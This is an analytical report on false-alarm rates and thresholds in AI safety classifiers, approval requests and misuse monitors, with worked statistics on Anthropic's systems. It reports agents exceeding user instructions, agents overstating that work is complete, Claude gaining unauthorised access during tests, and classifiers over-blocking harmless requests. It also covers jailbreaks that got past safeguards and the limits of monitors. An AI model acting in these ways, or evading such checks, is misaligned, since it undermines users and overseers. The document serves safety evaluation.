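Requiring both detectors to alarm also discards information. If a hazard scores just below the first threshold, the second detector never runs, however high its score would have been. Running both detectors on every event and combining their scores avoids this. If two detectors each have a d′ of 3 and their scores vary independently, the best combination has a d′ of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. If their scores for events of the same kind have a correlation of 0.5, the combined d′ is about 3.5. The drawback is that the second detector has to run on every event.

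### Which design suits which job

Graded alarms suit operators who have other work and cannot easily check an alarm, provided that the detector's scores separate likely hazards from unlikely ones. Designers should expect people to ignore an alarm level with a low PPV unless responding takes little effort. Reviewing such warnings together at the end of a shift might be easy enough, if the hazard can wait that long.

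Cross-checks work best when the data are clear, a check takes seconds and operators have time to spare. When hazards are rare, operators spend more time on checks for each hazard they find. At a PPV of 1%, they would check an average of 100 alarms per hazard, which would take about 13 minutes at eight seconds per check and more than three hours at two minutes per check.

A second detector is a better choice for that many false alarms if it uses different evidence and the hazard allows time for another test. It can also make cross-checks practical. In the example, it would cut operators' checking time per hazard found from almost 14 minutes to about 16 seconds if the detectors' errors were independent, or to about a minute and a half if their false alarms had a correlation of 0.1.

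Some jobs allow none of these designs, because the operator has no other data and no time for a second test. If a miss would also be far worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, whatever its PPV. Airline pilots usually work under such a rule for instructions from their collision-avoidance system. Where more than half of alarms are true, Manzey and colleagues would automate the response, since people would answer nearly all of them anyway. Automation suits cheap responses, such as reworking a container, better than an emergency shutdown, where a false alarm could cost far more.

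## Thresholds in AI classifiers that block requests

Companies that offer AI chatbots use classifiers to score requests and answers for signs of misuse. If a score reaches the threshold, the system automatically blocks the answer or passes the request to a less capable model. No operator decides whether to believe the alarm, so nobody can learn to ignore it. False alarms still hurt users whose requests are harmless, and the company may lose them as customers.

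### From a score to a block

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter called Jev, which estimates the probability that a text is harmful, in front of a small language model and sent it 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Without the filter, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. With the filter's threshold set at 0.5, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts but refused 10.8% of the harmless ones, including "What is suicide?" and a question about choking an opponent in judo. The harmless prompts came from a test set full of alarming words, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals.

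A second version blocked only prompts that scored 0.9 or more. If a prompt scored between 0.3 and 0.9, the model wrote an answer and Jev checked it before release. This system refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts and answered 5.6% of the harmful ones. Most of the change came from accepting more misses to reduce false alarms. The tiers did slightly better than a single threshold tuned to the same refusal rate, but this advantage was not consistent on prompts that Cognetti and Krishnamachari had held back from tuning.

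Anthropic trains its own classifiers to block requests, using a method described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. An AI model then uses the rules to generate many example requests and answers, and the classifiers learn from these examples.

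Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe newer classifiers that score an answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. A single high score ends the answer, so a long answer has many chances to trigger a false alarm. To limit this, the researchers trained one detector on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces).

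### What remains of the cry-wolf effect

A classifier that blocks requests has no cry-wolf effect in the strict sense, because it responds to every alarm whatever its positive predictive value (PPV). The fail-safe argument's assumption that every alarm leads to action therefore holds by design. The term "cry-wolf effect" applies here only by analogy, comparing operators who stop responding to alarms with users or companies who find other ways to escape them.

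When a classifier blocks a harmless request, the user can rephrase it, switch to another model or apply for an exemption. Unlike a nurse or an air traffic controller, the user has no duty to deal with the hazard, and usually knows that the request was harmless. If users leave, the classifier still detects harmful requests as well as before, but the company has a reason to raise the threshold, narrow the rules or drop the classifier. Any of these changes could let more harmful requests through.

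The best evidence for the analogy is that false alarms can keep a safeguard out of use. In 2025, Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat a prototype classifier. None found a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on all or most of the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused so many harmless queries, and needed so much computing power, that Anthropic thought it might not be practical to deploy. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even the improved version's use was limited by its refusals and the computing power it needed. False alarms were therefore only part of the reason in both cases.

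Evidence about users is weaker. It consists mostly of complaints, which don't show how many people left or learned to word their requests differently. Loosening a classifier isn't always a mistake, because its threshold may have been too low. A closer parallel to the cry-wolf effect would be a company that gave in to complaints and let through harmful requests it should have blocked, but complaints alone can't show that this has happened.

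### Refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05%

The best-known refusal figure for these classifiers comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind that year's announcement. It tested the improved system on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations and found that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was not statistically significant.

The 2026 system is a cascade, a form of the two-stage design discussed in the previous section. A probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on a month of live traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The final score is a weighted average of the two detectors'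 scores, so the probe's score still counts in the second stage.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older figure is an increase per conversation and the newer one is a rate per query. If a conversation contained five queries and false alarms were independent, 0.05% per query would be about 0.25% per conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the older design, which refused 0.073% of queries. A single classifier that read requests and answers together, without a cascade, refused 0.038%. The cascade's clearest benefit was therefore that it used about a fortieth of the single classifier's compute.

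The cascade may also be harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. But if the cascade were no better than the older design, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

### How often a block is correct

Even at the lowest of these rates, most alarms are false if harmful conversations are rare enough. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful and that the classifier detects 94% of the harmful ones.

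| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful conversations blocked | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 94 | 0.1% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 94 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 94 | 1.8% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the system blocks about 53 harmless conversations for each harmful one. It automatically blocks all 94 harmful conversations that the classifier detected, whereas human operators who matched their response rate to the PPV would act on about two of them.

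This makes a low threshold easier to defend than it would be for an alarm that people have to answer. The blocks are worthwhile on average if preventing one harm outweighs 53 wrongful blocks, or about 1,060 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Preventing serious help with a biological weapon would outweigh far more wrongful blocks than that. The same ratio would not be justified for a classifier that detects mild rudeness.

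Each row of the table describes a better detector than the one above it, since false alarms fall while the detection rate stays at 94%. Under the equal-variance model, d′ rises from about 3.9 in the first row to 4.8 in the last. If the company kept the first detector and raised its threshold until the false-alarm rate was 0.05%, it would detect only about 72% of harmful conversations.

### Why a trigger rate is not a false-alarm rate

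Companies often publish a trigger rate, the share of all traffic that sets off the classifier. It includes correct blocks as well as false alarms:

trigger rate = b × D + (1 − b) × F,

where b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. In the last row of the table, the trigger rate is 0.051%, almost the same as the false-alarm rate, because harmful conversations are so rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier would have a trigger rate of 0.144%, and about two thirds of its blocks would be correct.

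Accounts of the cascade do not make this distinction consistently. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, while Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are close if nearly all traffic is harmless. They can differ much more for a classifier that covers a common subject such as computer security, where many requests could serve either attack or defence and people disagree about which are harmful.

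Trigger rates also depend on whether they are counted per session or per request. Anthropic said that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. If a session contained 50 requests and each had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 5% of sessions would trigger them at least once. Comparing Fable 5's rate per session with the 2026 cascade's rate per request therefore doesn't show that Fable 5's classifiers were a hundred times as likely to trigger. The cascade also covered fewer subjects.

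An average block rate across all users also hides which users are blocked most. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and nearly all of those triggered the classifier, the average could stay below 5% while biologists could hardly use the model for their work.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

Developers usually set the threshold by running the classifier on a collection of harmless prompts and choosing the score that only a certain share of them reach. For a false-alarm rate of 1% on 10,000 prompts, they would pick the score that the top 100 prompts reach. This procedure, called calibration, needs no estimate of the base rate or of the harm a miss would cause. But it guarantees the chosen rate only for prompts like those in the collection.

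Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven detectors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. In the example of 10 million conversations, those rates would raise the number of wrongful blocks from 100,000 to between 200,000 and 360,000, and lower the PPV from about 0.1% to between 0.03% and 0.05%.

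Restoring the 1% false-alarm rate on the second collection required higher thresholds, which made the detectors miss more harmful requests. Karne counted misses among 344 harmful requests that a language model answered in some wordings but refused in others. One detector, Qwen3Guard, missed 245 of them before the change and 330 after. A developer who calibrates on unusually easy prompts will therefore underestimate how often the classifier raises false alarms and overestimate how much harm it can catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

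The gap can be wider when the calibration prompts do not come from real users. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 tidy instructions that dataset builders had selected. On real users' prompts, one detector's false-alarm rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on which language model it was guarding. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not rates this high. When they recalibrated this detector on real prompts for one of the models, its average detection rate across twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

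New tasks can have a similar effect. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines guardrails that judge AI agents' replies by their similarity to other text. A threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other when the tasks changed. The request templates and the source formats both changed, so the study cannot show which was responsible.

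Calibration can also produce a refusal rate below the target. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat with three of their systems, which then refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live queries. A company with plenty of live traffic can measure its refusal rate directly and adjust the threshold. A developer who downloads a ready-made classifier and keeps its default threshold may not discover a calibration error until users complain.

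### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a fire, a person who wants forbidden help can keep changing a request until it gets through. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on the next set. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system. The safeguards held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

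The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product because an automatic grader told participants whether they had succeeded, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary use, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain the classifiers against new attacks. Still, a company's reported detection rate reflects past attackers. If a classifier caught 94% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 12 times would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

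Detection rates vary widely even when attackers do not adapt. Tehabsim and colleagues tested published attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. For one kind of attack, the same detector caught all of the prompts when it guarded one language model and only 0.2% when it guarded another. In another case, the detection rate jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attack prompts had nearly identical scores just below the original threshold. The equal-variance model assumes smooth, bell-shaped score distributions, so it can be a poor guide when one method produces all the attacks.

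An average detection rate can also overstate what the classifier adds, because it counts requests that the language model would have refused anyway. Karne found that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, detectors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered. Both the model and its detectors seemed to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tended to miss the same requests. Combining two detectors helped little when their joint false-alarm rate had to stay at 1%.

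Adaptive attackers are another argument for a low threshold. Suppose an attacker can disguise a harmful request well enough to lower its score by one standard deviation. A classifier that catches 94% of undisguised harmful requests would catch only about 71% of disguised ones. Setting the threshold one standard deviation lower would let it catch 94% of the disguised requests, but would also raise a false-alarm rate of 0.05% to about 1.1%, resulting in about 22 times as many wrongful blocks.

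Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It argues that a minor jailbreak may get a request in this band answered without reaching the dangerous material beyond it.

### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier release. Its classifiers covered computer security, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. According to Anthropic, a request that triggered them went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system told the user. Almost all biology questions triggered them by design. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly and later explained that the alternative was to hold it back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers.

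Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government placed export controls on it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and argued that the technique had only gotten Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

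It tightened the safeguards anyway. On 30 June, it announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that harmless coding and debugging requests would now trigger the safeguards more often, but did not say by how much. Access returned on 1 July.

These events complicate the analogy with crying wolf, because the company was under pressure to reduce both false alarms and misses. The harm from false alarms was spread in small amounts across many users, whereas one publicised miss preceded a suspension of nearly three weeks. A company in that position may have good commercial reasons to keep its threshold low.

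Anthropic later loosened the safeguards. On 7 August, it announced a retrained biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's technical report on the model, *System Card* (2026), states that its security safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports that the company put the reduction at 60%.

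### A higher threshold, a new rule or a better classifier

A company can raise the threshold, make the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or narrow its definition of harmful to permit requests it used to block. Users would see fewer blocks after any of these changes.

| Date (2026) | Effect on false alarms | What Anthropic changed | Evidence on missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
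| 9 June | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions | Wide safety margin, with nearly all biology blocked | No progress on security test tasks, without attempts to evade the safeguards |
| 30 June | More harmless coding flagged, with no figure | New security classifier | One reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Rules rewritten, classifier retrained, boundary moved | A general assurance, with no rate |
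| 1 September | 60% fewer false positives | Some security work permitted, classifiers updated, wider safety margin | Near-complete detection on an internal test |

The August update seems to have combined all three kinds of change. Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, retrained the classifier on new examples and said its boundary had moved to let more requests through. It also said the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. Since Anthropic gave only a general assurance about detection, outsiders cannot work out how much each change contributed to the 85% drop.

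The rule change is easier to see in September. Fable 5.1 may search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but the safeguards still block searches in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. A rule change alone can greatly reduce the number of blocks. If 600 of every 1,000 security blocks had been for source-code searches, permitting those searches would remove 60% of the blocks even if the classifier became no better at recognising anything else.

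Anthropic's use of the term "false positive" also changed. In August, it counted very low-risk requests inside the safety margin as false positives. In September, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which may exclude harmless requests that the company blocks deliberately. Under the September definition, the safety margin can widen while false positives fall, even though users with harmless requests are still blocked.

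The September report offers some evidence of a better classifier. On a sample of earlier traffic, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 did of the work that was purely defensive, such as writing secure code and patching known flaws. Its classifiers also "fully saturate" an internal test of harmful security requests, meaning they caught essentially all of the requests. They resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's classifiers. If detection held up while blocks on defensive work fell, the classifier probably became better at telling harmful requests from defensive ones.

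However, a test that a classifier passes almost perfectly cannot reveal small differences between versions. The requests a company collects for testing may also be easier to recognise than those real attackers send.

Anthropic did not publish what share of the harmful requests in live traffic its classifiers missed. A company cannot measure that share exactly, but it could estimate it by having people or a stronger classifier examine a sample of the requests that got through, especially those that scored just below the threshold. Without that estimate, outsiders can see how much easier Fable 5 became to use, but not how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

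### The critics and the company

Critics raised concerns about both false alarms and misses. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported warnings from other security experts that the safeguards might be insufficient. Both concerns could be valid, because a classifier with limited discriminability will block some defenders and let some attackers through at any useful threshold.

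In Anthropic's defence, a fallback harms the user much less than a refusal, because someone whose harmless question goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer from a capable model. By the standard rule, a less harmful false alarm justifies a lower threshold. If a fallback does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, the best threshold for a classifier with a d′ of 4 drops by about 0.6 standard deviations. This argument is weaker for people who need abilities the older model lacks, such as a biologist designing a new protein.

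Another dispute concerned safeguards that users could not see. Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports that users called the redeployed model "nerfed" and "caged", and that Anthropic admitted it had "made the wrong tradeoff" by making safeguards invisible. Anthropic had promised in its launch announcement to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to another model, so the admission may concern other safeguards. This secondhand account is weak evidence of what the safeguards did or how many people they affected.

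Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn what gets through, because they cannot tell whether a request triggered it. Quick feedback was one thing that made Anthropic's 2025 demonstration easier to defeat. But harmless users cannot tell either, so they may conclude that the model is bad at their task, and they cannot report false alarms they never noticed. The company then receives fewer complaints about wrongful blocks, one of its main sources of evidence about where the threshold is too low.

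Exemptions let a company set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic gives vetted security and biology professionals access to versions of its models with looser safeguards in their field. If vetted users were only a hundredth as likely as others to make a harmful request, then under the standard rule, blocking them would require evidence a hundred times as strong. For a classifier with a d′ of 4, that could lower the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.025% and the detection rate from 95% to 70%. The lower detection rate is acceptable only if the vetting works, because an attacker who obtained an exemption would face the weaker safeguard too.

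## AI alerts and approval requests that people must judge

Some AI safeguards, unlike classifiers that block requests automatically, only alert a person, who then decides what to do. The cry-wolf effect can apply directly to these safeguards. There are few published experiments on people who review AI alerts, so most predictions about them are inferences from older work on cockpits, hospitals and simulated chemical plants. The best direct evidence comes from coding agents.

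### Approval requests from coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. These requests are in effect alarms with a very low threshold, because they appear for almost any action that could do damage. Nearly all of those actions are harmless.

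Claude Code users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone don't show carelessness, since a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Anthropic contrasts them with the 39% of proposed plans that users reject. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the contrast is weak evidence that they read commands less carefully than plans.

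Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier it wanted to use instead of approval requests.

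| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The cry-wolf effect predicts this decline, because the earlier requests had given testers no reason to expect danger. Habituation would also produce it. A difference between testers might too, if those who clicked through requests quickly were also the ones who reached 50.

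But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have read the requests, and others may not have recognised the danger. The experiment shows that people can be very poor at this task, but it may exaggerate how often developers would approve a command that threatened their own files, because the testers were not risking their own work.

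Many users have turned off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The air traffic controllers who suppressed false conflict alerts did much the same. For these users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is often no check.

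### Replacing most requests with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans. In this mode, a classifier decides whether each risky action can go ahead. Reading files and editing those within the project need no check. For most other actions, including shell commands, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage examines the same information, reasoning step by step.

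Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage seems to do more than raise the threshold. Under the equal-variance model, the two rates imply a d′ of about 2.9 for the first stage and 3.6 for the pair. With its threshold raised until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, the first stage alone would have missed about 41% of dangerous ones. Careful reasoning can apparently improve a detector even without new evidence. But the pair's 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

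Other tests have given very different miss rates.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Attacks that Apollo Research inserted into coding sessions, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| 142 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

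*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, describes the stress test behind the last figure, which was run by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich. They gave Claude Code tasks such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones. Some of the misses may be file edits, which never reach the classifier.

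The gap is less surprising given that the testers' commands were plainly dangerous, whereas the stress test consisted largely of cases where consent was in doubt. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't clearly authorise overwriting a project's history. A user who gives vague instructions should expect results closer to the stress test's, though probably not as bad, because its tasks were chosen for their difficulty.

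Most of auto mode's blocks are probably still false alarms. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% give a PPV of about 17%. With five false alarms for every true one, people might well stop paying attention. But the agent responds to a block first, usually by finding another way to do the task. The user has to step in only if the agent asks for approval or the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

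Frequent blocks don't show that a classifier is stopping harmful actions, because false alarms alone can produce them. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions have at least one block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would also have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

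Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The experiment suggests that having a person check whatever the classifier allows would add little safety, since testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows that the change is serious. The testers had no such warning, and the dangerous command looked like another routine request.

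### Misuse alerts for human reviewers

AI companies also look for harmful use after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations for Anthropic. After each answer, the system adds a short request for a safety assessment. Claude then judges whether the user's request may be harmful and what kind of harm it involves, notes whether it refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

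Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that rate would produce a very large review queue at the volume assumed in the table, which is 10 million conversations a day. The table also assumes that a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | True flags | False flags | PPV | Review time per day |
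|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78,000 | 99,000 | 44% | 5,900 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,800 | 99,900 | 7% | 3,590 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 780 | 99,990 | 0.8% | 3,359 hours |

Reading every flag in the middle row would take about 450 people working eight-hour shifts. The bottom row would take nearly as many people, so a company could not reduce the work much by attracting better-behaved users.

The priority score makes the job manageable by turning the flags into a graded alarm. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 harmful conversations in the middle row are high-priority, and 940 of them get a high score, as do 1% of the false flags. If no other flags score as high, reviewers would face about 1,940 conversations, nearly half of them harmful, and eight people could read them in a day. But about 6,900 less serious harmful conversations would remain unread in the queue. That may be an acceptable loss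 if the score separates serious cases from trivial ones.

Anthropic also reduces the queue by looking at patterns across conversations. Every night the system groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). If false flags were independent, a user with 20 harmless conversations a day would have an 18% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more.

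In practice, false flags are unlikely to be independent. A crime novelist or a toxicology student may set off the detector repeatedly for the same innocent reason. A business that sends 10,000 harmless conversations a day would also collect about 100 false flags daily, so a rule based on the number of flags needs to allow for how much each customer uses the model.

### A classifier as the yardstick

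The 78% measures agreement between two detectors, which may differ from the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment catches. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 78% of those. Self-assessment's detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how much of the other 20% it catches.

The stronger classifier's false alarms also distort the figure. If it wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, more than half of its flags would be false. Self-assessment would be scored as correct when it repeated those mistakes. Its correct flags would also be counted as false positives whenever the stronger classifier had missed the problem.

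Training may make the two detectors agree more than their accuracy justifies. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude to produce these assessments on examples from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it for giving similar priority scores. If the reference detector has the same blind spots as Mythos Preview, Claude will probably have them too, and comparing the two detectors cannot reveal them.

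Developers have good reasons to use such a yardstick. At a base rate of one in 1,000, people would have to read about a million randomly chosen conversations to find 1,000 harmful ones, and they would disagree about some of them. A smaller check would have people label a few thousand conversations, including some that neither detector flagged. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and this evidence doesn't depend on the yardstick. These cases show that self-assessment adds to the other methods, but they don't show how much misuse it still misses.

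### Who reviews the alerts

Misuse reviewers differ from most participants in alarm experiments because reviewing is their main job and they must decide on each alert they open. The volunteers in the intrusion-alert experiment were in a similar position and did not clearly miss more attacks when most alerts were false, but they worked for less than an hour. Reviewers may well become less careful after months of mostly false alerts, but this is an inference from other jobs.

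Some alerts now go to people who have other work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for business customers who don't want Anthropic to keep their data. Automated monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, including signs that an AI agent has exceeded its instructions. When it finds them, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's own security team to investigate. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations.

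The case contains no prompts or answers, though the customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud storage. To check an alert, a security team has to retrieve those records and work out what happened. In the simulated chemical plant, people checked most doubtful alarms when a check took seconds and they had time to spare. A team that receives Safety Cases alongside dozens of other security alerts may have neither quick checks nor spare time. But it knows its own business and may recognise at once that a suspicious series of requests was a planned security test.

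### Monitoring a company's own agents

The base rate of misbehaviour varies greatly between settings. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) used AI judges to look for agents that seriously overstated their success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete. The judges found this in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research group where Zhang works. If a monitor caught 90% of such sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 62% of its alerts would be correct at the first rate and 8% at the second.

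The base rate is far lower for catastrophic behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. That search left out some transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them.

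It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Even if each incident had produced ten transcripts, only about one in 230,000 of the transcripts Claude reviewed would have come from an incident. A person reading one transcript a minute would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read all 9.2 million.

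Letting a model do the second review was the only practical choice. The result is weaker evidence that the review would catch incidents nobody has found. A review that caught only half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four, and these four may have been easier to recognise because the company already knew what they looked like.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a more typical example of people judging alerts. The company had discovered that its filters for biological-weapons content had been off for conversations with outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review the messages, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

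| Source of the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not part of the reported review |
| Deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, although a handful could have had both good and bad uses. Sorting the alerts by source let them concentrate on the 62 with no obvious innocent explanation. But a harmful request can look identical to a test of the safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job testing safeguards at one of its contractors. Staff found nothing in a random 30 of the 378, but at 95% confidence, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning.

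In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The evaluation group METR reviewed that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

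METR based its review on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so its reviewers judged a description of the monitoring without testing it. Their doubts still matter, because when misbehaviour is rare, a lack of alerts is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a serious case.

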